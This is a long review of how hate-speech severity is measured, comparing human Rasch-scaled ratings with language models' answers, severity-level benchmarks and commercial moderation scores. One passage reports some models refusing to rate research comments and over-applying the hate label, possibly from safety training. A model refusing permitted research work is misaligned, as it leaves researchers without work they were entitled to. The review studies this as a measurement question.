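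The argument for several scales is that some raters understand a comment better than others. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue that raters who identify with the people a comment discusses can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters, though not necessarily harsher ones. Sachdeva and colleagues note that outsiders may mistake a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use among themselves, for hate speech. If an insider rates such a comment as less severe than an outsider does, averaging their ratings makes the score less accurate.

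Separate scales need much more data, though. Each comment in the corpus has only about four raters, so most have few or no ratings from any one minority group. Researchers would also have to decide which groups get a scale. Splitting annotators into two groups on each of race, politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation would produce 32 combinations, and people within each would still disagree. A platform using these scales would still have to make a single decision about whether to remove a post.

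Agreement within a group doesn't make its ranking right. Jiang and colleagues favour adapting moderation to each country, but they warn that local norms aren't necessarily ethical, citing places where death sentences for LGBTQ people may be acceptable. Raters there might give a low severity rating to a post calling for that punishment.

Sachdeva and colleagues propose interventions to bring majority annotators closer to the sensitivity of minority annotators, partly so that platforms don't leave minorities to label the hate aimed at them. Sang and Stanton object to training raters to agree, because it removes meaningful differences between them. Sachdeva and colleagues' proposal also depends on a moral judgment about whose sensitivity to follow. White annotators, too, rated comments about their own group as more hateful, but Sachdeva and colleagues reject sensitivity that reinforces white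 supremacy, so they don't treat every group's sensitivity as a standard for others.

OFAI's *GerMS-AT Dataset* contains 7,984 comments from an Austrian newspaper's website, which annotators rated for sexism from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). At least four of the 11 annotators rated each comment, and the dataset gives every rating along with a code for the person who made it. Other researchers can therefore fit a single corrected scale to the ratings or check whether two annotators put the same comments in a different order, neither of which they could do with only a published average.

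## Nine language models on a scale calibrated by people

*Rating the Raters*, by Sachdeva and Boudol, is the most direct test of whether language models order severity as people do, and where in the range they differ. They gave language models the ten-item survey that people answered for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and analysed the answers with the same family of Rasch models. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the survey for 5,990 comments. A wider set of 33 answered it for the 70 reference comments, each of which has at least 500 human ratings.

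The language models and the people worked under slightly different conditions. The prompt told each language model that it was "a tool for identifying and characterizing hate speech" and asked for one letter per question, with no explanation. The language models had to answer every question, whereas people skipped most of them if they saw no target group in a comment. People could also hover over a slur to see which group it might refer to. The definition of hate speech that Kennedy and colleagues gave people was longer than the language models' and added that a slur counts even if the person it is aimed at doesn't belong to the group it refers to.

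Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the language models' answers alone, to compare with the human one. They then estimated how strict each language model was on the human scale, keeping every comment's severity and every item's difficulty at the values estimated from people's answers. They also tested whether that strictness changed with the question, the order of the questions or the group a comment was about.

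### What a correlation of 0.916 shows

The scale built from the language models' answers ranked the 5,990 comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. This is strong evidence that models and people agree on the broad order from friendly to very hateful comments, but much weaker evidence that they agree on the order among the hateful comments.

If a rater correctly sorts comments into *k* equally large groups, from mildest to most severe, but orders the comments within each group at random, the Spearman correlation with the true order is 1 − 1/*k*² in a large sample. That is 0.75 for two groups, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for four. A rater who could only tell supportive, neutral, mildly hateful and very hateful comments apart would score above 0.916 if the four groups were equally large. The overall correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models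 can order comments within such groups, though they almost certainly do so better than chance.

The correlation of 0.916 also comes from pooling nine models' answers, which cancels out some of each model's errors, so someone who uses one model should expect a lower correlation. If each model's scores correlate at *r* with people's and at *s* with every other model's, the average of the nine correlates with people's at *r* × √(9 / (1 + 8*s*)). A pooled correlation of 0.916 would then mean about 0.83 for a single model if *s* is 0.8, or about 0.87 if *s* is 0.9. These values of *s* are only illustrative.

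A single model also can't make fine distinctions with this survey. With the merged answer options, its ten answers add up to a total between 0 and 21, so the 5,990 comments share only 22 possible scores, an average of more than 270 comments per score.

Errors in the human scores have the opposite effect, because they lower the correlation even for a model that orders every comment correctly. Most comments in the corpus have only a few raters. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 ratings from 7,912 people. If each person rated about six reference comments, the other comments average just over two ratings each. So the models may agree with people across the whole range more closely than 0.916 suggests.

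### A higher bar for the severe questions

On the scale built from the models' answers, the questions about disrespect, attack and insult were spaced much as they are on the human scale. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much higher than on the human scale. Relative to the milder questions, a comment had to be more severe for the models to answer yes to these questions than for people to do so.

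People need a slightly more severe comment to say yes to the overall hate speech question than to the dehumanization question. The models applied the hate speech label more readily than people did. Someone who relied on their answers would find more hate speech than human raters do, but less of it would count as dehumanizing or genocidal.

Sachdeva and Boudol found the same pattern when they put the models on the human scale and estimated a correction to each model's strictness for each question. Of the 90 corrections, 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about nine at *p* < 0.1, the loosest level they mark. The correction for hate speech was negative for all nine models, and those for dehumanization, violence and genocide were generally positive.

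A positive correction is relative to the model's own overall strictness, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is stricter than people on that question. For example, two invented models might have the same gap between mild and severe questions, and both have a correction of +1 for genocide. The first has an overall strictness of −0.2, which gives 0.8 on genocide, so it answers yes less readily than a person with a strictness of 0. The second has an overall strictness of −1.3, which gives −0.3 on genocide, so it answers yes more readily than that person.

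To explain the gap, Sachdeva and Boudol looked at the two comments on which people and models disagreed most. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of models (two of nine) rated it as dehumanizing. The other was about violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of people and 88% of models rated it as calling for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models (one of nine) rated it as calling for the killing of a large number of disabled people. Because these comments were chosen for their large disagreement, they help explain the gap but don't show its usual size.

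Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models probably read the severe questions more literally than people do. This fits both comments. The survey's example of dehumanization is comparing people to an animal, and telling someone to learn a language doesn't do that. Violence against disabled people isn't necessarily mass killing, either. Many people seem to have answered yes if they thought the comment was bad enough. This would also help explain why people's answers on violence and genocide were so strongly correlated in the corpus.

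If that's right, the models' answers aren't necessarily worse. The comment about learning the language appears to be the one Kennedy and colleagues used as their example of hostility, the level below dehumanization. If so, the scale's designers agreed with the seven models that said no, rather than with most of the human raters. A moderator who wants to know whether a comment calls for mass killing, rather than for violence in general, may also be better off with a literal answer, because the human scale barely separates the two.

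Literal answers could still put some comments in the wrong order. If models also read the questions about insult and respect literally, they could score a calm, official-sounding proposal for mass killing below a tirade of slurs. This is a prediction from how the scale works, not a finding by Sachdeva and Boudol.

The models tend to label any comment "hate speech" if negative language appears near a mention of a targeted group. Sachdeva and Boudol hypothesize that this comes from safety training, in which developers train a model to avoid harmful output. They don't test this, but one could give the same model the survey before and after safety training.

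The prompt is another possible cause. It tells the model that it is a tool for identifying hate speech, which may make the model more likely to find it, although the prompt adds that the comment may or may not contain any. The difference in definitions is a less likely cause, because people had the broader definition and should have said yes more often than the models, not less.

### Strictness and capability

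All nine models were less strict than the median person, meaning that they rated the same comments as more hateful across the ten questions as a whole. This is compatible with a higher bar on the severe questions, because overall strictness reflects all ten questions, most of which are mild. Half of people are also less strict than the median, so no single model is unusual in this respect, but it is surprising that all nine were on the same side.

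The table compares each model's strictness with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, as of May 2026.

| Model | Capability index | Strictness (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | −0.18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | −0.49 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | −0.40 |
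| Grok 4.1 | 38.6 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | −1.27 |

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 are 1.09 logits apart, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about three times GPT-5.4's. That gap is slightly larger than the distance on the human scale between the corpus's examples of dehumanization and violence. A service that switched from one model to the other would have to reset its cut-offs, even if both ranked comments in the same order.

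More capable models tended to be stricter, which brought them closer to the median person. Across the wider set of models, strictness had a correlation of 0.52 with the capability index (*p* = 0.0015). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest three reasons: changes over time in how companies train models after the initial stage, the spread of models that reason before answering, and a better ability to make nuanced judgments.

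A correlation of 0.52 means that capability accounts for about 27% of the differences in strictness. The correlation is higher among the nine models in the table, at about 0.91, or 0.73 without Llama. The *p*-value is somewhat too low because it treats the models as independent. About three-quarters of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and models from the same company are likely to have a lot in common. Still, strictness varied widely even among models from the same company.

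Refusals were rare among the nine models. Kimi refused 104 of the 5,990 comments, Gemini refused 44, and the other seven refused none. In the wider set, Claude Sonnet 4 refused eight of the 70 reference comments. Even eight refusals could matter, because only 20 of the 70 comments are examples of violence or genocidal speech. If a model mostly refuses the worst comments, its ratings will be missing from the severe end of the scale, where they are most needed. Refusals can also depend on how researchers access the model. Kimi refused five reference comments when Sachdeva and Boudol used it directly, and none when they used it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

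### High agreement, disordered answers

Sachdeva and Boudol also measured agreement on the reference comments. The first two columns of figures give Krippendorff's alpha among people and among the nine models. The last column gives the average weighted kappa between each model's answers and the median human answer.

| Item | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Kappa, model and median person |
|---|---|---|---|
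| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Humiliate | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Status | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Dehumanize | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Attack or defend | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

People agreed much more here than in the corpus as a whole, where Sachdeva and colleagues found alphas below 0.5 for every item before they merged any answers. This is unsurprising, because the reference comments are clear examples chosen from across the full range.

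The models agreed with one another more than people did on every item except genocide. They probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters would be. On the hate speech item, they agreed very well with one another (0.86) but had their lowest agreement with the median person (0.70), so checking only whether the models agreed would not have revealed this difference from people.

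On the violence question, the models agreed fairly well with one another and very well with people, but neither kind of agreement revealed that the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. When thresholds are out of order, one of the middle answers is never the most likely, however severe the comment is.

For example, suppose a rater is equally likely to answer "neither" or "agree" at a severity of 2, but equally likely to answer "agree" or "strongly agree" at a severity of only 1. For a comment with a severity of 1.5, and leaving out the two "disagree" answers, the model gives "neither" a probability of 38%, "agree" 23% and "strongly agree" 38%. "Neither" is the most likely of the three for milder comments and "strongly agree" for more severe ones, so the rater uses the question almost as if it had only two answers.

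That explains how disordered thresholds can occur alongside high agreement. If all the models jump from one end of the scale to the other at about the same severity, they will agree with one another, but "agree" and "strongly agree" won't stand for different degrees of violence. People had similar trouble with the severe questions, which is why the corpus's creators merged those answers. So the questions are probably as much at fault as the models, and anyone who gives these questions to a model should merge the answers too.

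Researchers can easily overlook disordered thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a similar method to ratings of summaries, with one Rasch model for people and another for language models. It checks that both groups use all five answers, but raters can do so and still have disordered thresholds. It also estimates a single set of thresholds for all the qualities that raters judged, which might hide disordered thresholds for just one quality.

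### Reversing the questions

The original prompt starts the survey with sentiment and works up to violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol also ran the survey in reverse order. Most models became stricter, but the change was statistically significant only for Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5, which are also the four lowest on the capability index. Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS).

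One possible explanation is that each answer influences the next. A model that has just called a comment negative, disrespectful and insulting may be more likely to call it dehumanizing, while a model that starts by answering no to the questions about genocide and violence may be less likely to answer yes to the rest. Sachdeva and Boudol also tested asking each question in a separate prompt, which removes both influences and so helps to tell them apart. GPT-OSS's strictness was −0.76 with the questions in the original order and −0.67 with separate prompts, a difference of only 0.09 logits. Reversing the questions raised its strictness by about 0.61. So for GPT-OSS, the early "no" answers seem to matter more than the early "yes" answers.

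MiniMax doesn't fit this explanation as neatly. With separate prompts, its strictness value fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which multiplies its odds of a more hateful answer by almost 1.9. Reversing the questions didn't change any model's strictness this much. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change with separate prompts, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than 0.15. Sachdeva and Boudol describe strictness as largely consistent between the two ways of asking, which is fair for most of the models but not for MiniMax.

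The reversed prompt changed the order of only eight of the ten questions, leaving the two about attack or defence and about hate speech at the end. It also dropped the dehumanization question's example about comparing people to an animal, so some of the change may be due to the wording rather than the order.

If a new prompt makes a model stricter by the same amount on every comment, the order of the comments doesn't change, but the shift affects comparisons between ratings made with different prompts. If a platform used GPT-OSS to rate comments in January, then rewrote the survey with genocide first and used the model again in June, hate speech would seem to have become milder even if nothing had changed on the platform.

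### The group a comment is about

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's strictness depended on which of 14 groups a comment was about. They found a significant difference in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were less strict than expected about comments targeting Muslims, and most were less strict about comments targeting Jews. The models were generally stricter about comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher bar than expected, and all the less capable ones had a lower bar. Llama 3.3 and Grok 4.1 had the most significant differences.

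As with human raters, these differences can change how comments about different groups rank in severity. If a model is less strict about Muslims than about gay people, it will rate an anti-Muslim comment as more severe than an anti-gay comment that people consider equally bad.

These differences are measured against scores from human raters, more than 80% of whom were white and very few of whom were Muslim, so they don't necessarily show bias in the models. The raters may have rated comments about Muslims as less severe than Muslims would. If so, a model that rates these comments as more severe could be closer to the judgment of the people targeted. The model could also be overreacting to any mention of Muslims, and the study's results fit both explanations.

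The stricter treatment of anti-gay comments may come partly from the missing part of the definition. Kennedy and colleagues' example of a slur aimed at somebody outside the group was an anti-gay slur used against Donald Trump. People, unlike the models, had therefore been told that such comments were hate speech. This directly affects only one of the ten questions, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

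### Testing the order at the top

The models may have been trained on the human ratings, which would make their agreement with people less impressive. UC Berkeley had put the corpus online by November 2022, including the comments, ratings and scores. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) argues that language models have very likely been trained on the texts in public hate speech datasets, since most come from social media, but that it is harder to tell whether they were also trained on the labels.

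Memorized ratings could have inflated the correlation of 0.916. They are a poor explanation for the gap on the severe questions, because a model repeating people's answers would have answered yes to the questions about dehumanization and genocide more often. If the models memorized some ratings, the real gap may be larger than Sachdeva and Boudol found.

The human ratings also date from 2019 and come from US workers who rated mostly English comments. Opinions about what counts as dehumanizing may have changed since then, so some of the gap between people and models could reflect changes between 2019 and 2026. New ratings from people would show how much of the gap is due to those changes. Testing whether the results hold in other languages would require new comments as well as new ratings.

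The paper reports no correlation for the most severe comments alone, which is a more serious problem than the other two. This correlation should be lower than 0.916 even if the models are equally accurate throughout the range, because severe comments differ less from one another in severity. If severity follows a bell curve, an overall correlation of 0.916 implies one of about 0.7 among the top tenth of comments. Only a correlation well below 0.7, such as 0.2, would therefore be a reason to think that the models do worse on the most severe comments.

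Sachdeva and Boudol could start with the ratings they already have. Thirty of the reference comments are examples of dehumanization, violence or genocidal speech, and each has hundreds of human ratings, so their human scores are precise. Calculating each model's correlation with the human scores on these 30 comments would reveal a badly scrambled order. It couldn't detect a modest drop in correlation, because with 30 comments the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.45 to 0.85.

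The other comments have too few ratings for this purpose. The typical error in a human score is about half a logit. If the true severities of the comments in the top band also have a standard deviation of half a logit, half the variance in their human scores is error, and even a model that rated every comment at its true severity would correlate with those scores at only about 0.71.

A better test would take a few hundred comments from the top of the human scale and have new human raters and each language model pick the more severe comment in the same pairs. This would show whether models order comments differently from people or only read the survey's questions more literally. The sample should include calm calls for mass killing and vicious slurs without threats, because the survey is most likely to misplace these. Researchers can use the old ratings to select the comments but not to score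 them, since some comments will be in the top band only because a few raters happened to be unusually harsh. They should also report how well the order from one half of the human raters predicts the order from the other half, because a model can't be expected to do much better than that.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run this test or published a replication of the study or a reply to it. The closest later work is *Beyond Hard Labels*, which gave comments from the same corpus to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It asked them only whether each comment was hate speech, so it doesn't show whether they would rate a threat as more severe than an insult.

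## Severity levels and confidence scores from models

Many people who want severity ratings ask a language model for a severity level. Others treat a classifier's confidence that a text is hateful as a measure of how hateful the text is. Few will give a language model ten questions and fit a Rasch model to its answers.

*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) studied 110 million messages from the social network Parler, and its main analysis counted a message as hateful if it contained a term from a list. As a check, GPT-4o graded how hateful each message in a sample was. Messages with a listed term averaged 2.39, and the others averaged 1.48. The difference supports the word list, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o gave its highest grades to the messages people would find worst. The study justifies using GPT-4o by citing research on identifying hate speech,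 which is a different task from grading its severity.

### Good order, wrong levels

In *From Triage to Impact*, Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026) had models choose severity levels for 1,200 Persian texts from X and Instagram. The texts are split equally among four categories: harmless, offensive (without attacking a group for a protected characteristic), hateful, and dangerous (inciting violence or serious harm).

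Eight models rated severity as Low, Medium, High or Severe in two versions of the task. In the direct version, they only chose a level. In the stepwise version, they first identified the kind of text, its target, its tactics (such as slurs or dehumanization), its moral themes, the words that showed these features, and the underlying message. The table gives weighted kappa and macro F1 for each version.

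| Model | Kappa, stepwise | Kappa, direct | Macro F1, stepwise | Macro F1, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 51 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 44 | 43 |
| o3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 45 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 44 | 27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.26 | 30 | 29 |

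Macro F1 gives credit only for exact matches. For each level, precision is the share of texts the model rated at that level that belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging to that level that the model rated correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

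Grok's stepwise results have a very good kappa of 0.83 but a macro F1 of only 51. A hypothetical model that rates 400 texts, 100 at each level, shows how these seemingly contradictory scores can occur together.

| Correct level | Rated Low | Rated Medium | Rated High | Rated Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

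This model chooses the wrong level half the time, but it is never off by more than one level. With squared penalties, its average penalty is 0.5, compared with 2.25 expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.78. Its F1 is 57 for Low and Severe and 44 for Medium and High, so its macro F1 is 51. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three levels, its macro F1 would drop only to 50, but its kappa would fall to 0.33.

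Near misses do little harm if moderators use the ratings only to decide which posts to read first. They matter much more if a service refers every Severe post to the police, because the invented model would miss half of them.

The prompt names the four levels but doesn't define them. Near misses are likely because the boundary between High and Severe may vary between models.

Working through the steps raised kappa for all eight models but raised macro F1 for only five. Macro F1 fell for Grok, o3 and Qwen3 Thinking. Kalhor and colleagues conclude that the steps consistently improve agreement on order, but some of that improvement may come from the scoring. In the stepwise version, a model that calls a text harmless has to leave the severity level blank. Texts without a valid level are excluded from kappa but included in macro F1, so a model that wrongly calls a mild text harmless lowers its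 macro F1 without hurting its kappa.

### Levels set by another model

The benchmark's main weakness is that its reference levels come from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the table measures how closely eight other models agree with Gemini. Gemini also worked through the same steps before choosing its levels, so a model that follows those steps is more likely to choose the same level as Gemini, whether or not people would choose it.

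Kalhor and colleagues compared Gemini's severity levels with human labels on 100 texts. Two native speakers, both computer engineering undergraduates, labelled the texts independently. They chose the same severity level 61.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. That percentage is impossible with exactly 100 texts, so it presumably leaves out texts without a level. One of the researchers then settled the disagreements. Gemini's levels agreed with the final labels with a kappa of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 69.

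The kappa of 0.96 is the best reason to take the benchmark seriously, but Gemini agreed with the final labels much more than the two annotators agreed with each other, which is surprising. The annotators didn't see Gemini's labels, but Kalhor and colleagues don't say whether the researcher who settled the disagreements did.

F1 is the same whichever set of labels counts as correct, so the macro F1 of 69 means that a model that gave exactly the human levels would score only about 69 against Gemini's labels. Grok's 51 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

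Gemini also influenced the choice of texts. It supplied keywords for finding 852 new posts on X, and the researchers dropped posts that didn't fit the intended category when they applied the annotation prompt. This may have removed some of the posts that are hardest to classify.

Gemini's severity ratings were closely linked to the tactic each text used. It rated 70% of the texts that incite violence or harm as Severe, and 51% of those that call for discrimination or exclusion. It rated most dehumanizing texts Medium or Severe, and put most stereotypes and conspiracy theories at lower levels. Because Gemini named the tactic and then chose the level in the same answer, these figures describe how Gemini rates severity rather than how Persian speakers do. The other 30% of the texts that incite violence or harm fell below Severe, although Bahador's scale would put any call to attack a group in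 its top two levels.

The reference data also include offensive texts that don't attack a protected group. As with the merged Amharic scale, some of the models' success may come from distinguishing these texts from calls for violence rather than from grading the severity of hate speech.

### Which levels models confuse

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested models against severity levels that people had checked. Its test set contains 988 chatbot replies, mostly to harmful requests, on 11 topics, including hate and discrimination. Severity depends partly on whether a reply merely discusses something harmful, gives instructions for it or encourages it, so the levels are only loosely comparable to levels of hate speech in posts.

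GPT-4o, a model from 2024, performed worst on the middle levels. The last column shows the results for BingoGuard, a model with 8 billion parameters that Yin and colleagues trained on graded replies.

| Level | F1, GPT-4o without examples | F1, GPT-4o with five examples | F1, BingoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 53 | 61 | 73 |
| 2 | 32 | 50 | 79 |
| 3 | 38 | 42 | 82 |
| 4 (most severe) | 56 | 65 | 81 |

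The invented model in the 400-text example also scored lower at the middle levels, even though it rated exactly half the texts at every level correctly. A middle level has neighbours on both sides, so texts from both can be wrongly assigned to it. GPT-4o's low scores at levels 2 and 3 therefore don't prove that it was worse at recognising those levels.

BingoGuard's results suggest that training can fix much of the problem, since its weakest level was level 1. But the training replies came from models trained to imitate replies from the same human-checked pool as the test set, which probably made the test easier. Human annotators didn't fully agree on the levels either, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on 200 replies.

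Errors at the top of the range are more worrying for a service that has to act on threats. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) had models grade posts about suicide as Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt. Depending on the method, 82% to 91% of the levels were right or off by one. Even a program that labelled every post Behavior would be within one level for every post in the top three levels. The prompted model with the highest figure, a version of Gemini, correctly labelled only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts. Suicide posts are different from hate speech, but the result shows that a model can score well on this measure and still often miss the most severe posts.

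Teams in a large Bangla competition labelled texts for severity, type of hate and target. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), one team's report, describes 35,522 training texts and 10,200 test texts with three severity levels: Little to None, Mild and Severe. The lowest level combines harmless texts with slightly hateful ones, so the scale divides clearly hateful speech only into Mild and Severe. A system could score well by identifying the harmless texts and still be poor at separating insults from threats. The teams could also train on thousands of labelled examples, which someone who only asks a chatbot for a severity level doesn't have.

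### Being sure is different from being severe

A service that treats a model's confidence as severity can rank a slur well above a possible threat. For example, a moderation model might be 98% confident that a comment using a familiar slur as a casual insult is hateful, but only 55% confident about "Nice mosque, it would be a shame if it caught fire," because the writer could be sincerely worried about fire safety.

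The order could change if the model also estimated how severe each comment would be, assuming it was hateful. Suppose the slur would be at level 2 and the threat at level 5, with harmless comments at 0. The expected level is then 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 for the slur and 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 for the threat. Ranking by expected level puts the threat first, and that is the comment a moderator most needs to see, although 2.75 describes it poorly because its actual level is probably either 5 or 0.

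Confidence is usually somewhat related to severity, because more people recognize more severe comments as hateful. The Rasch estimates from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus show how this relationship weakens at high severity. The yes-or-no hate speech item has a difficulty of 0.86, so for a rater with a strictness of 0, the Rasch model gives the following chances of a yes for four of the corpus's examples. The last column shows the chance that most of 101 such raters would say yes.

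| Example | Severity | One rater says yes | Most of 101 raters say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.18 | 58% | 95% |
| Dehumanization | 1.51 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| Violence | 2.55 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Genocidal | 2.69 | 86% | over 99.9% |

Scores from a classifier that predicts how many people would call a comment hateful could still rank these four comments. This wouldn't work with a classifier that predicts the majority's answer, because it should score the last three near 100%. Developers often train classifiers on majority labels, and the better such a classifier gets, the less useful it will be for grading the worst comments, since all of their scores will be closer to 100%.

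### Confidence in guard models

Yin and colleagues checked whether confidence rises with severity in guard models, which label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. They recorded the probability each model gave the word "unsafe" at the start of its answer. For two of the models, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity. For LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard, the average was above 0.9 at every level.

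The averages above 0.9 can't include every harmful reply and presumably cover only those that the models flagged as unsafe. BingoGuard flagged only 19% of the level 1 replies, so it gave "unsafe" a probability below 0.5 for the other 81%. Its average over all level 1 replies could therefore be at most about 0.6.

The share of replies flagged at each level gives a fuller picture.

| Level | LlamaGuard3 | MD-Judge | BingoGuard |
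|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 2 | 46% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 (most severe) | 75% | 90% | 97% |

The models responded to severity mostly in the lower half of the range. Their results were almost the same at levels 3 and 4, with LlamaGuard3 flagging slightly fewer replies at level 4. A low probability of "unsafe" is therefore some evidence that a reply is mild, but a high probability does little to distinguish bad replies from the worst ones.

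Yin and colleagues also compared replies to the same request. Of 279 requests with more than one reply, the probabilities ranked the replies in a different order from their severity for 56 with LlamaGuard3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard. Random probabilities would misorder the replies to at least half of the requests, so error rates of 20% to 29% show that the probabilities contain information about the order of severity. BingoGuard had the most mismatches, even though Yin and colleagues had trained it to predict severity levels as a separate task. Someone who wants a severity rating from BingoGuard should use its predicted level rather than its confidence.

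### Confidence and human votes

Confidence may be a better guide to how much people disagree. *Beyond Hard Labels*, published in November 2026, asked three models to write down the probabilities that the right answer to the hate speech question was yes, no or unclear. It then compared these with people's votes on 2,235 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, each with at least two votes.

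The study measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Using all three probabilities, instead of treating the most likely answer as certain, reduced the gap from 0.232 to 0.178 for Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.332 to 0.280 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.293 to 0.268 for GPT-5.6 Luna. People also agreed most on the comments that each model rated with the highest certainty, although the pattern was less consistent at intermediate levels of certainty.

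No model could have reached 0, because a comment with two votes can only have a split of 100–0 or 50–50. A model that correctly predicts that 70% of people would say yes will look wrong either way.

The three models' stated confidence also differed widely. Luna gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 95% on 88% of the comments, compared with 52% for Qwen3 and only 6% for Sonnet 5. A service that acted only at 95% or higher would therefore act on hardly any comments with Sonnet 5. Sachdeva and Boudol found differences in strictness that also call for separate cut-offs, but because of these differences in confidence, even two models that always gave the same answer could need different ones.

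These votes don't measure severity, but researchers could test directly, and with little effort, whether the models' confidence does. They would take the comments that most people call hateful and check whether the models' probability of "yes" still rises with the corpus's severity score.

### What commercial scores mean

Three widely used moderation services return numbers or levels that are easy to confuse. The table gives their meaning, according to the companies' documentation, and their status in early December 2026.

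| Service | What it returns for hateful text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | A severity level | Available |
| Jigsaw's Perspective API | The likelihood that someone will see the text as toxic | Closes after December 31, 2026 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Confidence that the text belongs in a category | Available |

Only Microsoft describes its output as severity. Its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the service with an older one that gave yes-or-no answers. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Content Safety* describes scores from 0 to 7, while the version built into Microsoft's Foundry platform has four levels: Safe, Low, Medium and High.

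Microsoft puts stereotypes and prejudiced opinions at Low, insults and dehumanization at Medium, and calls for violence and praise of genocide at High. This order is close to the one in the expert schemes, but some details are odd. Low includes "positive characterization or protection of the Identity groups", so a comment defending a minority could get the same level as a stereotype about it. High also includes vulgar language aimed at an individual and claims of superiority used to justify discrimination, so it doesn't separate these from a call to wipe out a group.

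Customers choose the severity level at which the filter acts, but Microsoft's labels could lead them to choose the opposite of what they want. Microsoft calls the Low setting the least restrictive, although it flags the most content, everything from Low upward. It calls High the most restrictive, although that setting flags only the most severe content.

Perspective's toxicity score is the probability that someone will perceive a text as toxic, according to *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, an archived version of Perspective API's home page. A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 therefore means that more readers would object, not that they would object more strongly. Another version of the home page describes scoring a phrase by its "perceived impact", which sounds much more like severity. But Perspective offers a separate score for severe toxicity, which would be unnecessary if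 the ordinary toxicity score measured severity. The toxicity score's moderate correlation with Kennedy and colleagues' scale also suggests that it measures something else.

Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not directly help users move from Perspective to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who use such services as measuring instruments. Anyone who has used Perspective to track toxicity over several years will have to switch to another instrument in 2027, and a jump in scores at that point may reflect the switch rather than a change in what people post.

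OpenAI defines its category scores as the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a text contains content in the category. In an older version of its documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The scores don't measure how hateful a text is. OpenAI's one distinction that resembles severity is its separate category for hateful content that includes violence or serious harm. A high score in that category is better evidence that a comment is severe than a very high score in the hate category.

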